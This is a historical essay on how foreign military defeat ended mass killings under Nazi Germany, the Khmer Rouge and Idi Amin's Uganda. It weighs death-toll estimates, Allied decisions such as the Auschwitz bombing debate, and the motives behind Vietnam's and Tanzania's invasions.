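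| Auschwitz | Early 1942–November 1944 | About 1,000,000 | 27 January 1945 |

The SS stopped the gassing at Auschwitz in early November 1944, before the Soviet army arrived, and Himmler ordered the crematoria destroyed. He probably wanted to hide the evidence from the approaching army, and he may also have hoped to bargain with the Western Allies. Either motive would make the halt an indirect result of the Soviet advance.

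The advance also set off a last wave of killing. The SS did not want prisoners to fall into enemy hands alive, partly because it still wanted their labour and partly because they were witnesses. In mid-January 1945 it marched nearly 60,000 prisoners out of Auschwitz through the snow. Guards shot those who fell behind, and as many as 15,000 prisoners died. When Soviet soldiers arrived on 27 January, they found about 7,000 people, most of them very ill. Similar marches left other camps until the last days of the war. The historian Daniel Blatman estimates that about 250,000 of the more than 700,000 prisoners in the concentration camps at the start of 1945 were dead by May. Many of the dead were not Jewish.

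American troops reached Buchenwald on 11 April, Dachau on 29 April and Mauthausen on 5 May, and the British reached Bergen-Belsen on 15 April. The Allies filmed and photographed these camps, so they became the public's picture of the Holocaust, though the SS had murdered far more people at Treblinka. More than 13,000 former prisoners at Bergen-Belsen were too sick or starved to recover and died after the British took over the camp.

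Most of the victims were already dead when Soviet troops entered Majdanek. Hilberg's yearly figures give 4.3 to 4.4 million deaths by the end of 1943, about 85 percent of his total of 5.1 million. The Hungarian deportations ended two weeks before the troops reached the camp. If the SS gassed some 330,000 of those deportees on arrival, the share rises to a little over 90 percent.

Hilberg's total is at the low end, however. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, contrasts it with the 5.96 million of the sociologist Jacob Lestchinsky, and the two used population figures for different years. Even if the true total was six million and all the extra deaths came after July 1944, which all the evidence contradicts, the share killed by then would still be about 78 percent. A fair estimate is that around nine in ten of the Jews who died in the Holocaust were dead before Allied troops could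 reach any major camp.

### What the Allies fought for and what they knew

None of the Allied governments went to war to save Jews. Britain and France declared war on 3 September 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland and they feared it would go on to dominate Europe. The Soviet Union, which had signed a pact with Germany the month before, took eastern Poland and supplied Germany with grain and oil until Germany attacked it in June 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, and Germany declared war on it four days later. States that overthrow murderous regimes usually go to war for security reasons like these.

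By December 1942 the American, British and Soviet governments knew that at least 2 million Jews were dead and 5 million more were in danger, according to United Nations archive documents reported by the Los Angeles Times. On 17 December the Allies publicly condemned the extermination and promised to punish those responsible. By Hilberg's figures, the toll was already close to 3.9 million, so even governments that believed their own reports underestimated it by almost half.

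The newspaper adds that the Allies did little to protect Jews or offer them sanctuary. The Allies argued that winning the war came first. This argument had some force, because by then only an army could reach most of the remaining victims. But it was a poor reason for refusing visas to people who had already escaped to neutral countries or might still do so.

In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. Their reasons were military and political, including keeping Stalin in the alliance. But the policy mattered greatly for the Jews still alive, because a negotiated peace might have left the regime in control of some of the territory where they lived.

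### Should the Allies have bombed Auschwitz?

In June 1944, during the Hungarian deportations, Jewish leaders asked the Allies to bomb the railway lines to Auschwitz or the gas chambers. John McCloy, the US Assistant Secretary of War, refused, saying the raids would divert aircraft from decisive operations and probably would not work. Churchill supported the idea, but the British Air Ministry did not carry it out.

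The historian David Wyman revived the question in 1978 and argued that McCloy's reasons were unsound. American heavy bombers were already flying from Italy to the region. On 20 August 1944 they attacked the synthetic fuel and rubber works at Monowitz, less than eight kilometres from the gas chambers, and returned several times. Wyman also showed that the War Department had rejected the requests without seriously studying them. He thought that if bombs had destroyed the gas chambers, the SS would have struggled to rebuild them so late in the war and would have had to find other ways of killing on that scale.

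James Kitchens, an air force historian, answered in 1994 that Wyman had overestimated what the bombers could do. Many of their bombs landed hundreds of metres from the target, and the gas chambers stood close to barracks full of prisoners. When the Americans bombed Monowitz again in September 1944, stray bombs killed dozens of prisoners in the main Auschwitz camp. Railway crews could usually repair a broken line within days. Some Jewish leaders opposed bombing at the time because they feared it would kill prisoners, and the Jewish Agency in Palestine at first voted against asking for it.

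Browning's account of one massacre strengthens the doubts about whether bombing railways would have stopped the killing. In July 1942 the police did not deport the Jews of Józefów, a village in the Lublin district, because the line to Sobibor was out of use and the SS was short of trains. They sent the young men to a labour camp and shot about 1,500 women, children and old people in the forest. In 1944, however, the SS would have had to shoot many more people each day, with fewer men to do it.

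Detailed reports on Auschwitz reached London and Washington only around the end of June, and the last big transports from Hungary left on 8 July. A raid planned at once would probably have come too late for most of the Hungarian Jews, but it could have come before August, when the Germans deported more than 60,000 people from the Łódź ghetto to Auschwitz. Bombing the gas chambers might have saved some thousands or tens of thousands of lives and would certainly have killed prisoners. The Allies should at least have studied the option properly. But bombing could reasonably have been expected to save, at most, a small fraction of the lives that the ground armies saved by ending German rule.

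### What the defeat prevented

The officials at Wannsee had a list, by country, of about 11 million Jews. Yad Vashem reproduces it, and it includes 330,000 in England, 4,000 in Ireland, 8,000 in Sweden and 18,000 in Switzerland, none of which Germany had conquered. The numbers were far from accurate, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial at the villa, but the list still served as a target. The regime still held to this aim in October 1943, when the war was going badly. That month Himmler told SS officers and party leaders in Posen that he had decided to kill women and children as well as men. Evans, in *Ordinary Germans and the ‘Final Solution’*, counts these among Himmler's most notorious words.

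About a third of Europe's Jews survived, many because the German army never reached them or retreated before the SS could kill them. In the summer of 1942 a small SS unit was ready to follow Field Marshal Rommel's army through Egypt into Palestine, where roughly half a million Jews lived. Rommel's defeat at El Alamein kept the unit from getting there, so the Allied armies were protecting Jews well before they liberated any.

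Two other plans concerned far more people. Herbert Backe, the state secretary in the food ministry, drew up the Hunger Plan to feed the German army and people from Soviet farmland by starving the Soviet cities and northern regions that depended on it. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* describes its purpose as securing supplies for the army in the third year of the war. According to notes from a meeting on 2 May 1941, state secretaries accepted that millions of people would starve if Germany took what it needed. Economic guidelines issued three weeks later classed tens of millions of people as surplus who would have to die or move to Siberia. An SS general, Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, testified at Nuremberg that Himmler had spoken of reducing the Slav population by 30 million.

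Historians do not seriously dispute that the occupiers used hunger to kill on an enormous scale, but they disagree about how far the expected 30 million deaths were an agreed policy. Christian Gerlach and Alex Kay see a deliberate programme of mass starvation that state and army leaders accepted. Klaus Jochen Arnold and Gert Lübbers, replying to Kay, doubt that the notes of 2 May record a binding decision, and think they may show officials calculating the consequences of living off the land. Gerlach concedes that the original scheme soon proved impossible, since the army had too few men to seal off whole regions and stop people looking for food. The Germans instead starved those they could confine or surround. About 2 million Soviet prisoners of war had died by early 1942, most of them from hunger, cold and disease, and around a million civilians died in besieged Leningrad. Timothy Snyder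 estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens to death.

Generalplan Ost, the General Plan for the East, was a set of SS drafts for settling Germans in Poland and the western Soviet Union and removing most of the people who lived there. One draft has not survived, but Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied eastern territories, discussed it in a memorandum in April 1942. He reported that the SS intended to remove about 31 million people over some thirty years, including at least 80 percent of the Poles, mostly to western Siberia. That summer Himmler received a later version by the agronomist Konrad Meyer and approved its general direction.

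It is hard to say how many people this would have killed. Wetzel wrote that Germany could not simply liquidate the Poles as it was liquidating the Jews, and he proposed other ways of getting rid of them. Deporting tens of millions of people to Siberia without food or housing would still have killed a great many, but estimates of tens of millions of deaths assume that the SS would have carried out the whole plan. The drafts kept changing, and no order from Hitler adopting any of them has survived. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg acquitted Meyer on the charges relating to the plan. But the SS did begin to carry it out, expelling about 110,000 Poles from the Zamość region from November 1942 to make room for German settlers. Work on the larger plan petered out in 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad.

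The plan is better evidence of what Nazi leaders wanted than of what they could have done. The Soviet army made it impossible to carry out more than two years before the regime fell. In this sense, foreign armies checked the regime through years of fighting as well as the final conquest, but a count of how killings end includes only the conquest.

### Could anything else have ended the regime?

The SSRC essay correctly holds that domestic opposition played no significant role in ending the Final Solution, but Hitler might have been removed without foreign defeat. In November 1939 Georg Elser, a carpenter working alone, planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall that went off about thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. On 20 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded a few metres from Hitler and only wounded him. If either man had killed him, the regime might have changed course or broken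 up.

The second attempt is weak evidence that an internal check could work without an external one. Some of the plotters had opposed Hitler on moral grounds for years, but they found enough allies to act only once Germany was clearly losing. By then about nine in ten of the Jewish victims were dead. Some historians think the Allied demand for unconditional surrender made it harder to recruit other generals, because the plotters could not promise them that a coup would bring a better peace.

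Some of the killers refused to take part, but that did not stop the killing either. Before the massacre at Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded the police battalion, tearfully told his men that any of the older ones who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen of some 500 did so. Others asked to stop once the shooting had begun, and several officers let them go. Most carried on until dusk and completed the massacre. These men had grown up before the Nazis took power, and many came from a social class that had voted against the Nazis. Their conduct gives reason to doubt that a regime will run short of people willing to kill, even when it allows them to decline.

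Public pressure had some effect once. In August 1941 Hitler halted the central gassing of disabled Germans after a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, condemned it from the pulpit and unrest spread. By then doctors had killed about 70,000 people. The murders continued more quietly, by drugs and starvation, in institutions across the country. Unlike most Jews in Poland and the Soviet Union, the disabled victims had relatives in Germany who could complain.

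The regime might eventually have changed by itself, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin's death. Hitler was 56 in 1945 and in poor health. A successor might have been less murderous, though in 1942 or 1943 the likely candidates included Himmler and Göring. Defeat may not have been the only thing that could have ended the killing, but nothing else was likely to end it soon enough to help the people in danger, and that matters more for judging the Allied armies.

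### Did the war make the genocide possible?

A common objection to crediting the Allies is that without the war there would have been no Holocaust. Until 1941 the Nazis mostly tried to force Jews to leave. The war closed the escape routes. It also blocked the regime's plan to deport Europe's Jews to Madagascar, where large numbers would also have died, because Britain still controlled the sea. Killing was easier to organise and hide behind the front lines. Hitler saw the connection, and when he authorised the murder of disabled patients in October 1939, he backdated the document to 1 September, the day the war began.

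Browning's work partly supports the objection. *The Origins of the Final Solution* (Browning 2004) places crucial decisions amid the "euphoria of victory" between July and October 1941, when German leaders thought the Soviet Union was beaten. Gerlach puts Hitler's basic decision in December 1941, after the war had become a world war. On both accounts, the fighting affected the timing. But Browning (2005) sees more continuity than break between the decisions of 1941 and the ethnic cleansing of 1939 and 1940, and thinks that decision-making continued into 1942 and beyond. The regime was already treating whole populations as things to relocate or remove before it decided to murder every Jew.

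The Nazis sought the war. Browning (2023) explains that from the 1920s Hitler saw history as a struggle between races for land, with war as its natural condition. He wanted the territory where most of Europe's Jews lived, and he regarded the Jews as Germany's chief enemy. His war in the east would necessarily bring several million of them under his control.

The objection is therefore right about Germany's war but mostly wrong about the Allies'. Poland's Jews fell into German hands because Germany invaded, two days before Britain and France declared war. Had Britain and France stayed out in 1939, Germany would still have held western Poland and would have been freer to attack the Soviet Union. Poland and the Soviet Union together were home to about 5.5 million Jews.

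## Cambodia: the Vietnamese invasion and its aftermath

Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in thirteen days, from the invasion on 25 December 1978 to the fall of Phnom Penh. Roughly four in five people in Cambodia were still alive when the Vietnamese arrived, whereas about nine in ten of the Jews who died in the Holocaust were already dead when the Allies reached the Nazi camps. The Vietnamese invasion could therefore save many more lives. But Vietnam did not invade for that purpose, and it probably would not have invaded at all if the Khmer Rouge had not attacked Vietnamese villages.

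### Raids across the border

The Khmer Rouge and the Vietnamese communists had been allies until 1975, when each defeated a US-backed government. Even then, the Khmer Rouge leaders suspected Vietnam of wanting an Indochinese federation that it would dominate, as Fandom's *Cambodian–Vietnamese War* explains. Their troops clashed over islands and parts of the border within weeks of the two victories, but both governments showed some restraint through 1976.

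In 1977 the Khmer Rouge began attacking Vietnamese towns and villages. On 30 April, the second anniversary of the fall of Saigon, they raided An Giang province and killed hundreds of civilians. Refugees cited in Kiernan's *Pol Pot-regimen*, the Swedish edition of his history of the regime, said that civilians left the border towns of Ha Tien and Chau Doc in mid-May because of shelling. More raids followed that autumn. A letter from a Vietnamese party newspaper, reprinted in The New York Review of Books, described one in which soldiers surrounded a village at midnight, killed people with axes and sharpened sticks, and beheaded a family of seven. Vietnam had good reason to publicise such stories, and the magazine's essayist warned that propaganda coloured nearly everything outsiders knew about Cambodia, but later evidence supports the general picture.

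Vietnam struck back in December 1977 and sent tens of thousands of troops into Svay Rieng, the Cambodian province nearest Ho Chi Minh City. The Khmer Rouge broke off diplomatic relations on 31 December. The Vietnamese withdrew within about a week, and the Khmer Rouge declared victory. In February 1978 Vietnam proposed a ceasefire in which both armies would pull back five kilometres from the border under international supervision. The Khmer Rouge did not accept. In April they crossed into the Vietnamese commune of Ba Chuc and killed almost 3,000 civilians in less than two weeks. The Cambodia Daily's *Whatever happened to Vietnam's forgotten veterans* notes that the victims included Khmer as well as Vietnamese.

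Cambodia had fewer than eight million people when it provoked Vietnam, a country of about fifty million that had just outlasted the United States. It seems to have done so partly because its leaders believed their own account of the revolution. In June 1976 a party magazine claimed that it was impossible for the enemy to attack, and in December Pol Pot told the party that its enemies were no stronger than it was, according to Kiernan. In May 1978 Phnom Penh radio set a target of thirty dead Vietnamese for every dead Cambodian, and said that at this rate two million Cambodian soldiers could destroy the whole Vietnamese population.

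### The purge of the Eastern Zone

The party ran the country through regional zones, and the Eastern Zone, along the Vietnamese border, was the mildest for some time. For *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia*, Kiernan interviewed 87 people who had lived there. Of the 67 who were not Khmer Rouge officials, only ten described specific killings by eastern officials in 1975 and 1976, with about 190 victims in all. Most said there had been enough to eat in those years. Almost all Cambodians thought the east was the safest part of the country until 1977.

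Many eastern officials had trained with Vietnamese communists, and the party leadership, known as the Center, came to regard them as traitors. The December 1977 invasion deepened this suspicion, because the Center blamed the eastern commanders for failing to stop it. In May 1978 the Center sent in troops from other zones. According to Kiernan's *Rebel Revolutionaries*, these troops killed most of the zone's party leaders within a week and then attacked its civilians, whom the Center accused of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". So Phim, who headed the zone, killed himself in June.

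Kiernan puts the deaths in the east by December 1978 at more than 100,000 and possibly as many as 250,000. In the oral history interview *Massacres in the Eastern Zone of Cambodia*, he treats the higher figure as the probable one and calls 1978 the year with the most killings. He gives the zone's population as 1.5 million in one place and 1.7 million in another, so between 6 and 17 percent of its people died in about six months. Troops shot many of the victims in their villages and deported others to the west of the country, where they were killed later. The range is wide because it rests on interviews rather than a count of bodies.

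Some eastern units fled into the jungle and fought back. This was the most serious revolt the regime faced, but it had no foreign army behind it, and the Center defeated it. The survivors escaped to Vietnam with large numbers of supporters and asked for help. They joined earlier defectors such as Hun Sen, a regimental officer who had fled in June 1977 and later became Cambodia's prime minister.

### Thirteen days

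On 2 December 1978 Vietnam publicly introduced the exiles as the Kampuchean United Front for National Salvation, with Heng Samrin, a former Eastern Zone commander, as its president. The front helped Vietnam portray the coming war as a Cambodian effort, but Vietnamese soldiers did nearly all the fighting. Vietnam sent about 150,000 troops, while the front had at most 20,000 and probably fewer who could fight.

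The regime's army was perhaps half the size of the invading force. It placed most of its troops near the border, where Vietnamese tanks and aircraft could go around them and cut them off. The towns on the Mekong fell within days, and the road to the capital was open. The leaders fled west by road and air, and the Vietnamese found Phnom Penh almost empty, since the Khmer Rouge had driven out its two million residents in 1975.

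Vietnam's larger, better-equipped army would probably have won in any case, but the regime's purge and its loss of popular support help explain why the war took less than two weeks. The purge had removed the commanders who knew the eastern front best and driven some of them over to the Vietnamese side. The regime had also separated children from their parents, banned meals at home and killed people for stealing food, and by 1978 even many of the poor peasants in whose name it ruled had turned against it. Few people were willing to defend it, and many used the confusion to leave their work sites and go home.

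The Khmer Rouge's mass killings helped make the regime easy to defeat. This may not be true of other regimes. Nazi Germany killed more people and fought on for years, partly because most of its victims were foreigners and its army stayed loyal.

### Why China did not save its ally

China protected the regime and supplied it with arms, money, advisers and diplomatic support. Fockens (2026), in *Kampuchea and Vietnam*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, argues that such aid can also encourage mass killing. Foreign support for a leader who has rivals in his own movement makes him strong enough to destroy them, which he may do through mass killing. The argument fits the attack on the Eastern Zone quite well. But the thesis compares only Cambodia and Vietnam, which differed in many other ways, so it can't show how much the Chinese aid mattered.

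China sent no troops when Vietnam invaded. Pol Pot had asked for Chinese "volunteers" in 1978, but a senior Chinese delegation that visited Phnom Penh that November promised none. The most obvious reason was that China has no border with Cambodia, so its army would have had to pass through Vietnam or Vietnam's ally Laos, or come by sea to a single port. Such an expedition would have been very hard to supply, and the regime collapsed before anyone could have organised one.

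China also had political reasons not to fight in Cambodia. On 3 November 1978 Vietnam signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, under which the two countries would consult each other if either was attacked. China shared a long and tense border with the Soviet Union and could not be sure how Moscow would respond. Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, was also trying to rebuild an army and an economy damaged by the Cultural Revolution and to establish full diplomatic relations with the United States. He preferred to punish Vietnam along its border with China, which the Chinese army could reach.

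Chinese protection may have worked better as a deterrent than as a defence. Vietnam seems to have hoped at first that a Cambodian uprising would overthrow the Khmer Rouge, and it did not launch a full invasion until it had its treaty with the Soviet Union. But a distant protector that fears a larger war can leave its client exposed to a neighbour willing to risk one.

### How many people died

Any estimate of the lives Vietnam saved depends on how quickly people were dying, and therefore on the death toll. Researchers have tried to work out that toll from interviews, population figures and graves.

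Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, concluded that between 1.67 and 1.87 million people had died under the Khmer Rouge. He made two calculations. The first started with about 7.89 million people in April 1975 and assumed that births would have exceeded normal deaths by 1 percent a year, which gave an expected population of 8.21 million in January 1979. Later official counts implied that only 6.36 million were alive, so about 1.85 million people were missing. The second added up separate estimates for each ethnic and regional group and gave 1.67 million deaths, or 21 percent of the 1975 population. He had begun by projecting family losses from a survey of some 500 Cambodians in 1979 and 1980 onto the whole country (*Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating*).

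The same paper puts Cham losses at about 90,000 out of 250,000, or 36 percent, roughly double the rate for the Khmer majority. The writer Ysa Osman put Cham deaths at 500,000 or more. Kiernan points out that the Cham would then have had to make up a tenth of the population, while counts since the nineteenth century put them at around 3 percent.

Heuveline estimated the uncertainty in the death toll. He projected the population forward from the 1962 census to the day the Khmer Rouge took power, and backward from the 1998 census to the day they fell. The difference between the two, after allowing for births, migration and normal mortality, gives the excess deaths. Because nobody knows the inputs exactly, he gave 47 of them ranges of plausible values and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. Ninety-five percent of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million, and he found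 a 69 percent chance that the true figure lies between 1.5 and 2.25 million.

His method also separates violent deaths from the rest. Hunger and disease kill mainly the very young and the old, so a large excess of deaths among adults, especially men, points to violence. He estimated 1.09 million violent deaths, more than 80 percent of them male. Kiernan disagrees with him less about the total than about how people died, and thinks that only about a third of the victims were killed directly, which would be fewer than 600,000.

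The Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), an archive in Phnom Penh, looked for the graves instead. DC-Cam's *Cambodia's Killing Fields* lists more than 390 sites, which its staff found with satellite positioning and interviews with local witnesses. By 2004 the staff had mapped 20,442 burial pits and estimated that they held about 1.1 million bodies. The researcher Craig Etcheson treated these as execution victims, assumed that executions accounted for 30 to 50 percent of all deaths, and suggested that the full toll might approach three million. Kiernan rejects this because nobody has counted the bodies in most of the pits or established how the people died, and a survivor reported that some graves in Pursat province held people who had died of hunger or disease. His objection seems right, so the survey is weak evidence for a national total, though it is very good evidence that killing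 took place all over the country.

The highest figure, 3,314,768, came from the government that Vietnam installed. In 1982 and 1983, officials asked households nationwide to report their dead. Families had scattered, so several households could report the same person, and Tufts University notes that officials also added estimates from exhumed graves, which counted some people again. Researchers at DC-Cam later thought the total might be about 50 percent too high, according to The Phnom Penh Post, which would put the toll nearer two million. Heuveline found less than a 1 percent chance that the toll exceeded three million. The government also had a motive to accept a high number, since the crimes of the Khmer Rouge were the best justification for its own existence. Even so, Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror* records that the Khmer Rouge leaders Pol Pot and Khieu Samphan themselves admitted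 to 800,000 and a million deaths, respectively.

| Estimate | Evidence | All deaths | Violent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiernan | Population figures and interviews | 1.67–1.87 million | About a third of the total |
| Heuveline | Censuses of 1962 and 1998 | 1.2–2.8 million | 0.73–1.46 million |
| Tribunal's demographers | Earlier surveys and studies | 1.75–2.2 million | 0.8–1.3 million |
| DC-Cam | Mass-grave survey | No direct estimate | Up to 1.1 million bodies, most causes unverified |
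| Phnom Penh government | Household reports | 3.3 million | No reliable figure |

### How many lives the invasion saved

The regime lasted a little under 45 months. Kiernan's lower total averages about 37,000 deaths a month, and Heuveline's median about 43,000. At those rates, another year of Khmer Rouge rule would have killed 450,000 to 510,000 more people.

The death rate at the end could have been higher than the average, since Kiernan places the worst slaughter in the last six months. Heuveline's model also assumes that between half and all of the excess deaths occurred in the second half of the regime's rule. If three quarters did, about 64,000 people a month died in that half. The three-quarters share is an assumption, but it fits survivors' accounts of the hunger of 1977 and the purges that followed.

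Even without the invasion, the worst of the killing might not have continued. The Center had already killed or deported much of the east's population, and violence in some other zones eased in late 1978 while the regime prepared for war. The leaders might also have run out of suspected enemies, or allowed people more food. Their record gives no reason to be confident of this, since each purge had led to another. A fair guess is that several hundred thousand more people would have died in another year, though the toll could have been much lower or higher.

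Invading a year earlier would probably have saved more lives. Vietnamese troops were already inside Svay Rieng at the start of January 1978. If they had gone on to Phnom Penh, most of the 100,000 to 250,000 people who died in the eastern massacres might have lived, along with many in other zones. But Vietnam would have had to invade without the Soviet treaty and without most of the Cambodian allies it later gained because of the purge. The Khmer Rouge started the border war and carried out the massacres, but Vietnam's limited attack may have made things worse for the easterners, because it humiliated and frightened the Center and left them exposed to its revenge when the Vietnamese withdrew.

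### What Vietnam said it was doing

When the UN Security Council met in January 1979, Vietnam's ambassador, Ha Van Lau, described two separate wars. He said that in the first, Vietnam had defended itself against Khmer Rouge attacks, and that in the second, the Cambodian people had risen up and overthrown Pol Pot on their own. Vietnam did not claim that it had invaded to stop mass killing.

Vietnam's claim of self-defence has a lot of truth in it, because the Khmer Rouge raids were real and Vietnam had offered a truce. It is much more doubtful that self-defence could justify removing the whole government and staying for a decade. The claim that Cambodian rebels overthrew Pol Pot was mostly fiction. Rebels in the east had risen against him, but they had lost, and Vietnamese divisions took Phnom Penh.

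Vietnam's truce offer of February 1978 is the best evidence that it invaded more for its own security than to rescue Cambodians. Refugees had been reporting mass killings for nearly three years, yet the truce would have left the Khmer Rouge free to continue them inside Cambodia. Until the end of 1977, Vietnam had also publicly addressed the Khmer Rouge as comrades. It began broadcasting reports of their atrocities only after the diplomatic break, when these could help turn Cambodians against Pol Pot.

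Vietnam's leaders also had a strategic reason to act. They had quarrelled with China, and a hostile Chinese ally on their south-western border, which came within about 60 kilometres of Ho Chi Minh City, could have helped China surround them. Some historians give more weight to Vietnam's ambition to lead Indochina, and the long occupation tends to support this view. Security and ambition are hard to separate because a friendly government in Phnom Penh served both.

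Vietnam's motive for invading made no difference to the survivors once they were rescued, but it greatly affected whether a rescue would happen. If the Khmer Rouge had killed just as many Cambodians but kept the peace with Vietnam, it would probably have stayed in power.

### Hunger and the Chinese attack

The invasion came in the middle of the rice harvest. People walked across the country to look for their relatives, the retreating Khmer Rouge took or destroyed food stores, and farmers planted far less in 1979 than they needed to. Some aid workers feared that millions would starve. International aid helped to prevent that, though the new government and the politics of the Thai border both delayed it. Heuveline's model assumes about 150,000 famine deaths in late 1979 and early 1980, with a wide margin of error. The Khmer Rouge were responsible for some of these deaths because they had left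 people weak and the farms in ruins. Even if one blames the invasion for all of them, the famine killed about as many people as four months of Khmer Rouge rule at its average death rate.

China began its punitive attack on Vietnam on 17 February 1979, sending at least 200,000 troops across the northern border. They captured several provincial towns, including Lang Son, after heavy losses. On 5 March China announced that it had achieved its aims, and its army left within two weeks. Tens of thousands of people probably died on both sides combined, though both governments disputed the figures. China had shown that the Soviet Union would not fight for Vietnam, but the attack did not restore the Khmer Rouge to power because Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia.

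### Survival on the Thai border

After losing power, the Khmer Rouge gathered their remaining units in the hills and forests along the Thai border. Thailand let Chinese weapons through to them, and they got food and recruits from refugee camps. In 1982 they joined a coalition with two non-communist groups, the royalists of Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's former ruler, and the followers of Son Sann, a former prime minister. Researchers at Tufts University say the Khmer Rouge had backing from China, the United States and most Western countries. China armed them directly. The United States supported the coalition diplomatically and sent aid to the two non-communist groups, and people still dispute how much American help reached the Khmer Rouge.

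Vietnamese troops stayed until September 1989. Cambodians at first saw them as liberators but soon as occupiers, according to Echoes & Reflections' *Genocide in Cambodia, 1975-1979*, a guide for teachers. The government they protected, led by former Khmer Rouge such as Heng Samrin and Hun Sen, jailed its opponents and forced villagers to clear forest and build defences near the border, where many died of malaria or stepped on mines. It killed far fewer people than its predecessor. The civil war continued, Vietnam lost many thousands of soldiers, and the occupation left it isolated for years.

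### When Democratic Kampuchea lost its UN seat

Democratic Kampuchea, the Khmer Rouge state, kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations after Vietnam drove it from power. In September 1979 the General Assembly accepted its delegation by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions. Many governments that voted for it detested the Khmer Rouge but did not want to reward an invasion. China wanted to punish Vietnam, the United States was working with China against the Soviet Union, and Thailand and its neighbours feared that Vietnam would not stop at Cambodia.

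Accounts differ on when the Khmer Rouge lost Cambodia's UN seat because it changed hands in stages. Tufts University gives 1993, while Echoes & Reflections says the Khmer Rouge held it for twelve years, which points to 1991. They held the seat alone until 1982 and then as the leading force in the coalition. In February 1990 the coalition dropped the name Democratic Kampuchea. That July the United States stopped supporting the coalition's claim to the seat, and in September the four Cambodian parties agreed that a new Supreme National Council should represent the country. The council's delegation, under Sihanouk, took its place in the General Assembly in September 1991. The best date for the end of Democratic Kampuchea's hold on the seat is therefore 1990 on paper and 1991 in practice. The 1993 date makes sense only because the Khmer Rouge were one of the four parties on the council, which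 lasted until an elected government replaced it that year.

The peace agreement signed in Paris on 23 October 1991 put the country under a large UN mission and led to the elections of May 1993. The Khmer Rouge boycotted the elections and resumed fighting, killing ethnic Vietnamese civilians in several raids. By then China had stopped arming them, and large groups of their soldiers began to defect to the government. Pol Pot died near the Thai border in April 1998 as a prisoner of his own movement, whose last significant units surrendered within a year.

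## Uganda: the overthrow of Amin and the killing that followed

Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles took Kampala on 11 April 1979, three months after Vietnam took Phnom Penh. Both wars began with a murderous regime's attacks on its neighbour. Killing on the scale seen under the Khmer Rouge ended in Cambodia when the regime fell, but in Uganda revenge killings began as soon as Idi Amin's soldiers fled. Within two years the army of Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown in 1971, was killing civilians at a rate that may have been higher than Amin's.

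### How the war began

Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, never recognised Amin's government. He gave Obote asylum, and in 1972 he allowed Ugandan exiles to invade from Tanzania. The invasion failed, Amin bombed Tanzanian border towns, and Somalia's president brokered an agreement under which both armies pulled back ten kilometres from the border. Six years later Tanzania still had almost no defences there.

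By then Amin was losing control of his army. *Beyond Idi Amin* (Lowman, 2020), a doctoral thesis drawing on 76 interviews and testimony to two official inquiries, describes a new purge of Acholi and Langi soldiers in 1977, which some units resisted by force. In April 1978 a car crash badly injured the vice-president, Mustafa Adrisi, who had a following among the troops. His escort thought it was under attack, and several units mutinied.

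The usual explanation for the war is that Amin attacked Tanzania to distract these soldiers. Another is that loyal troops chased mutineers across the border. Several former Ugandan officers blame a lieutenant colonel, Juma Butabika, who they say sent his battalion into Tanzania after a bar fight and told Amin later. Amin seems to have directed his army less closely by 1978 than the first explanation requires, but he did decide what to do with the land once his troops held it.

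On 25 October 1978, between 2,000 and 3,000 Ugandan soldiers with tanks entered the Kagera Salient, about 1,900 square kilometres of Tanzania between the border and the Kagera River. They looted farms and killed civilians. On 1 November Amin announced that the land now belonged to Uganda, and the next day Nyerere declared war.

### From the Kagera River to Kampala

Tanzania's first counter-attack failed because of poor planning, according to *Tanzanian-Ugandan War 1978-1979*, an entry in a conflict database on the military history site OnWar. The Ugandans withdrew anyway in mid-November, burning and looting as they left. Nyerere could have stopped there if he had only wanted to recover Tanzania's territory.

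He went further in stages. In January Tanzanian troops captured Mutukula, a border town on high ground from which the Ugandans could still threaten Kagera. In February they took the southern towns of Masaka and Mbarara, because Amin had not given up his claim to the salient and the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) had not condemned his invasion. Lowman notes that the plan at this point was to install a temporary government in those two towns. The plan grew to cover the whole country as the Ugandan army gave way.

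Libya's intervention came too late to save Amin. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, sent more than 2,000 troops, including militiamen, and the Palestine Liberation Organization sent several hundred fighters. On 10 and 11 March they joined Amin's army in a counter-attack at Lukaya, on the road to Kampala, which became the largest battle of the war. About 200 Libyans and 200 of Amin's soldiers died, compared with nine reported deaths among the Tanzanians and Ugandan exiles. OnWar repeats a story that Tanzanian soldiers went into battle believing the Arabs had come to restore the slave trade. Amin's army began to collapse after Lukaya, and most of the Libyans left by air in early April after a two-day battle for Entebbe.

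About 1,000 soldiers were left to defend Kampala against three Tanzanian brigades and a battalion of exiles, and they lost the city within two days. Amin fled to Libya and later to Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003 without standing trial. The last recorded fighting took place near the Congolese border on 27 May.

The Ugandan exiles mattered more politically than militarily. OnWar lists 3,000 exiles and 4,000 Tanzanians when the offensive resumed in February. Other counts give about 2,000 exiles and a larger Tanzanian force. Most of the exiles belonged to groups loyal to Obote or to Yoweri Museveni, a younger rebel leader. In late March Nyerere sponsored a conference in the Tanzanian town of Moshi, where the rival groups formed the Uganda National Liberation Front and chose Yusuf Lule, a former university head, to lead it. The Caravan's *Editor's Pick* (2025) shows soldiers and civilians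 dancing in Kampala on 13 April, after Lule took office as president.

| Side | Forces | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | About 20,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Libya | More than 2,000, perhaps 4,500 | 500 | No figure |
| Tanzania | Up to 150,000 mobilised, far fewer at the front | 373 | 1,500 |
| Ugandan exiles | 2,000 to 3,000 | 150 | No figure |

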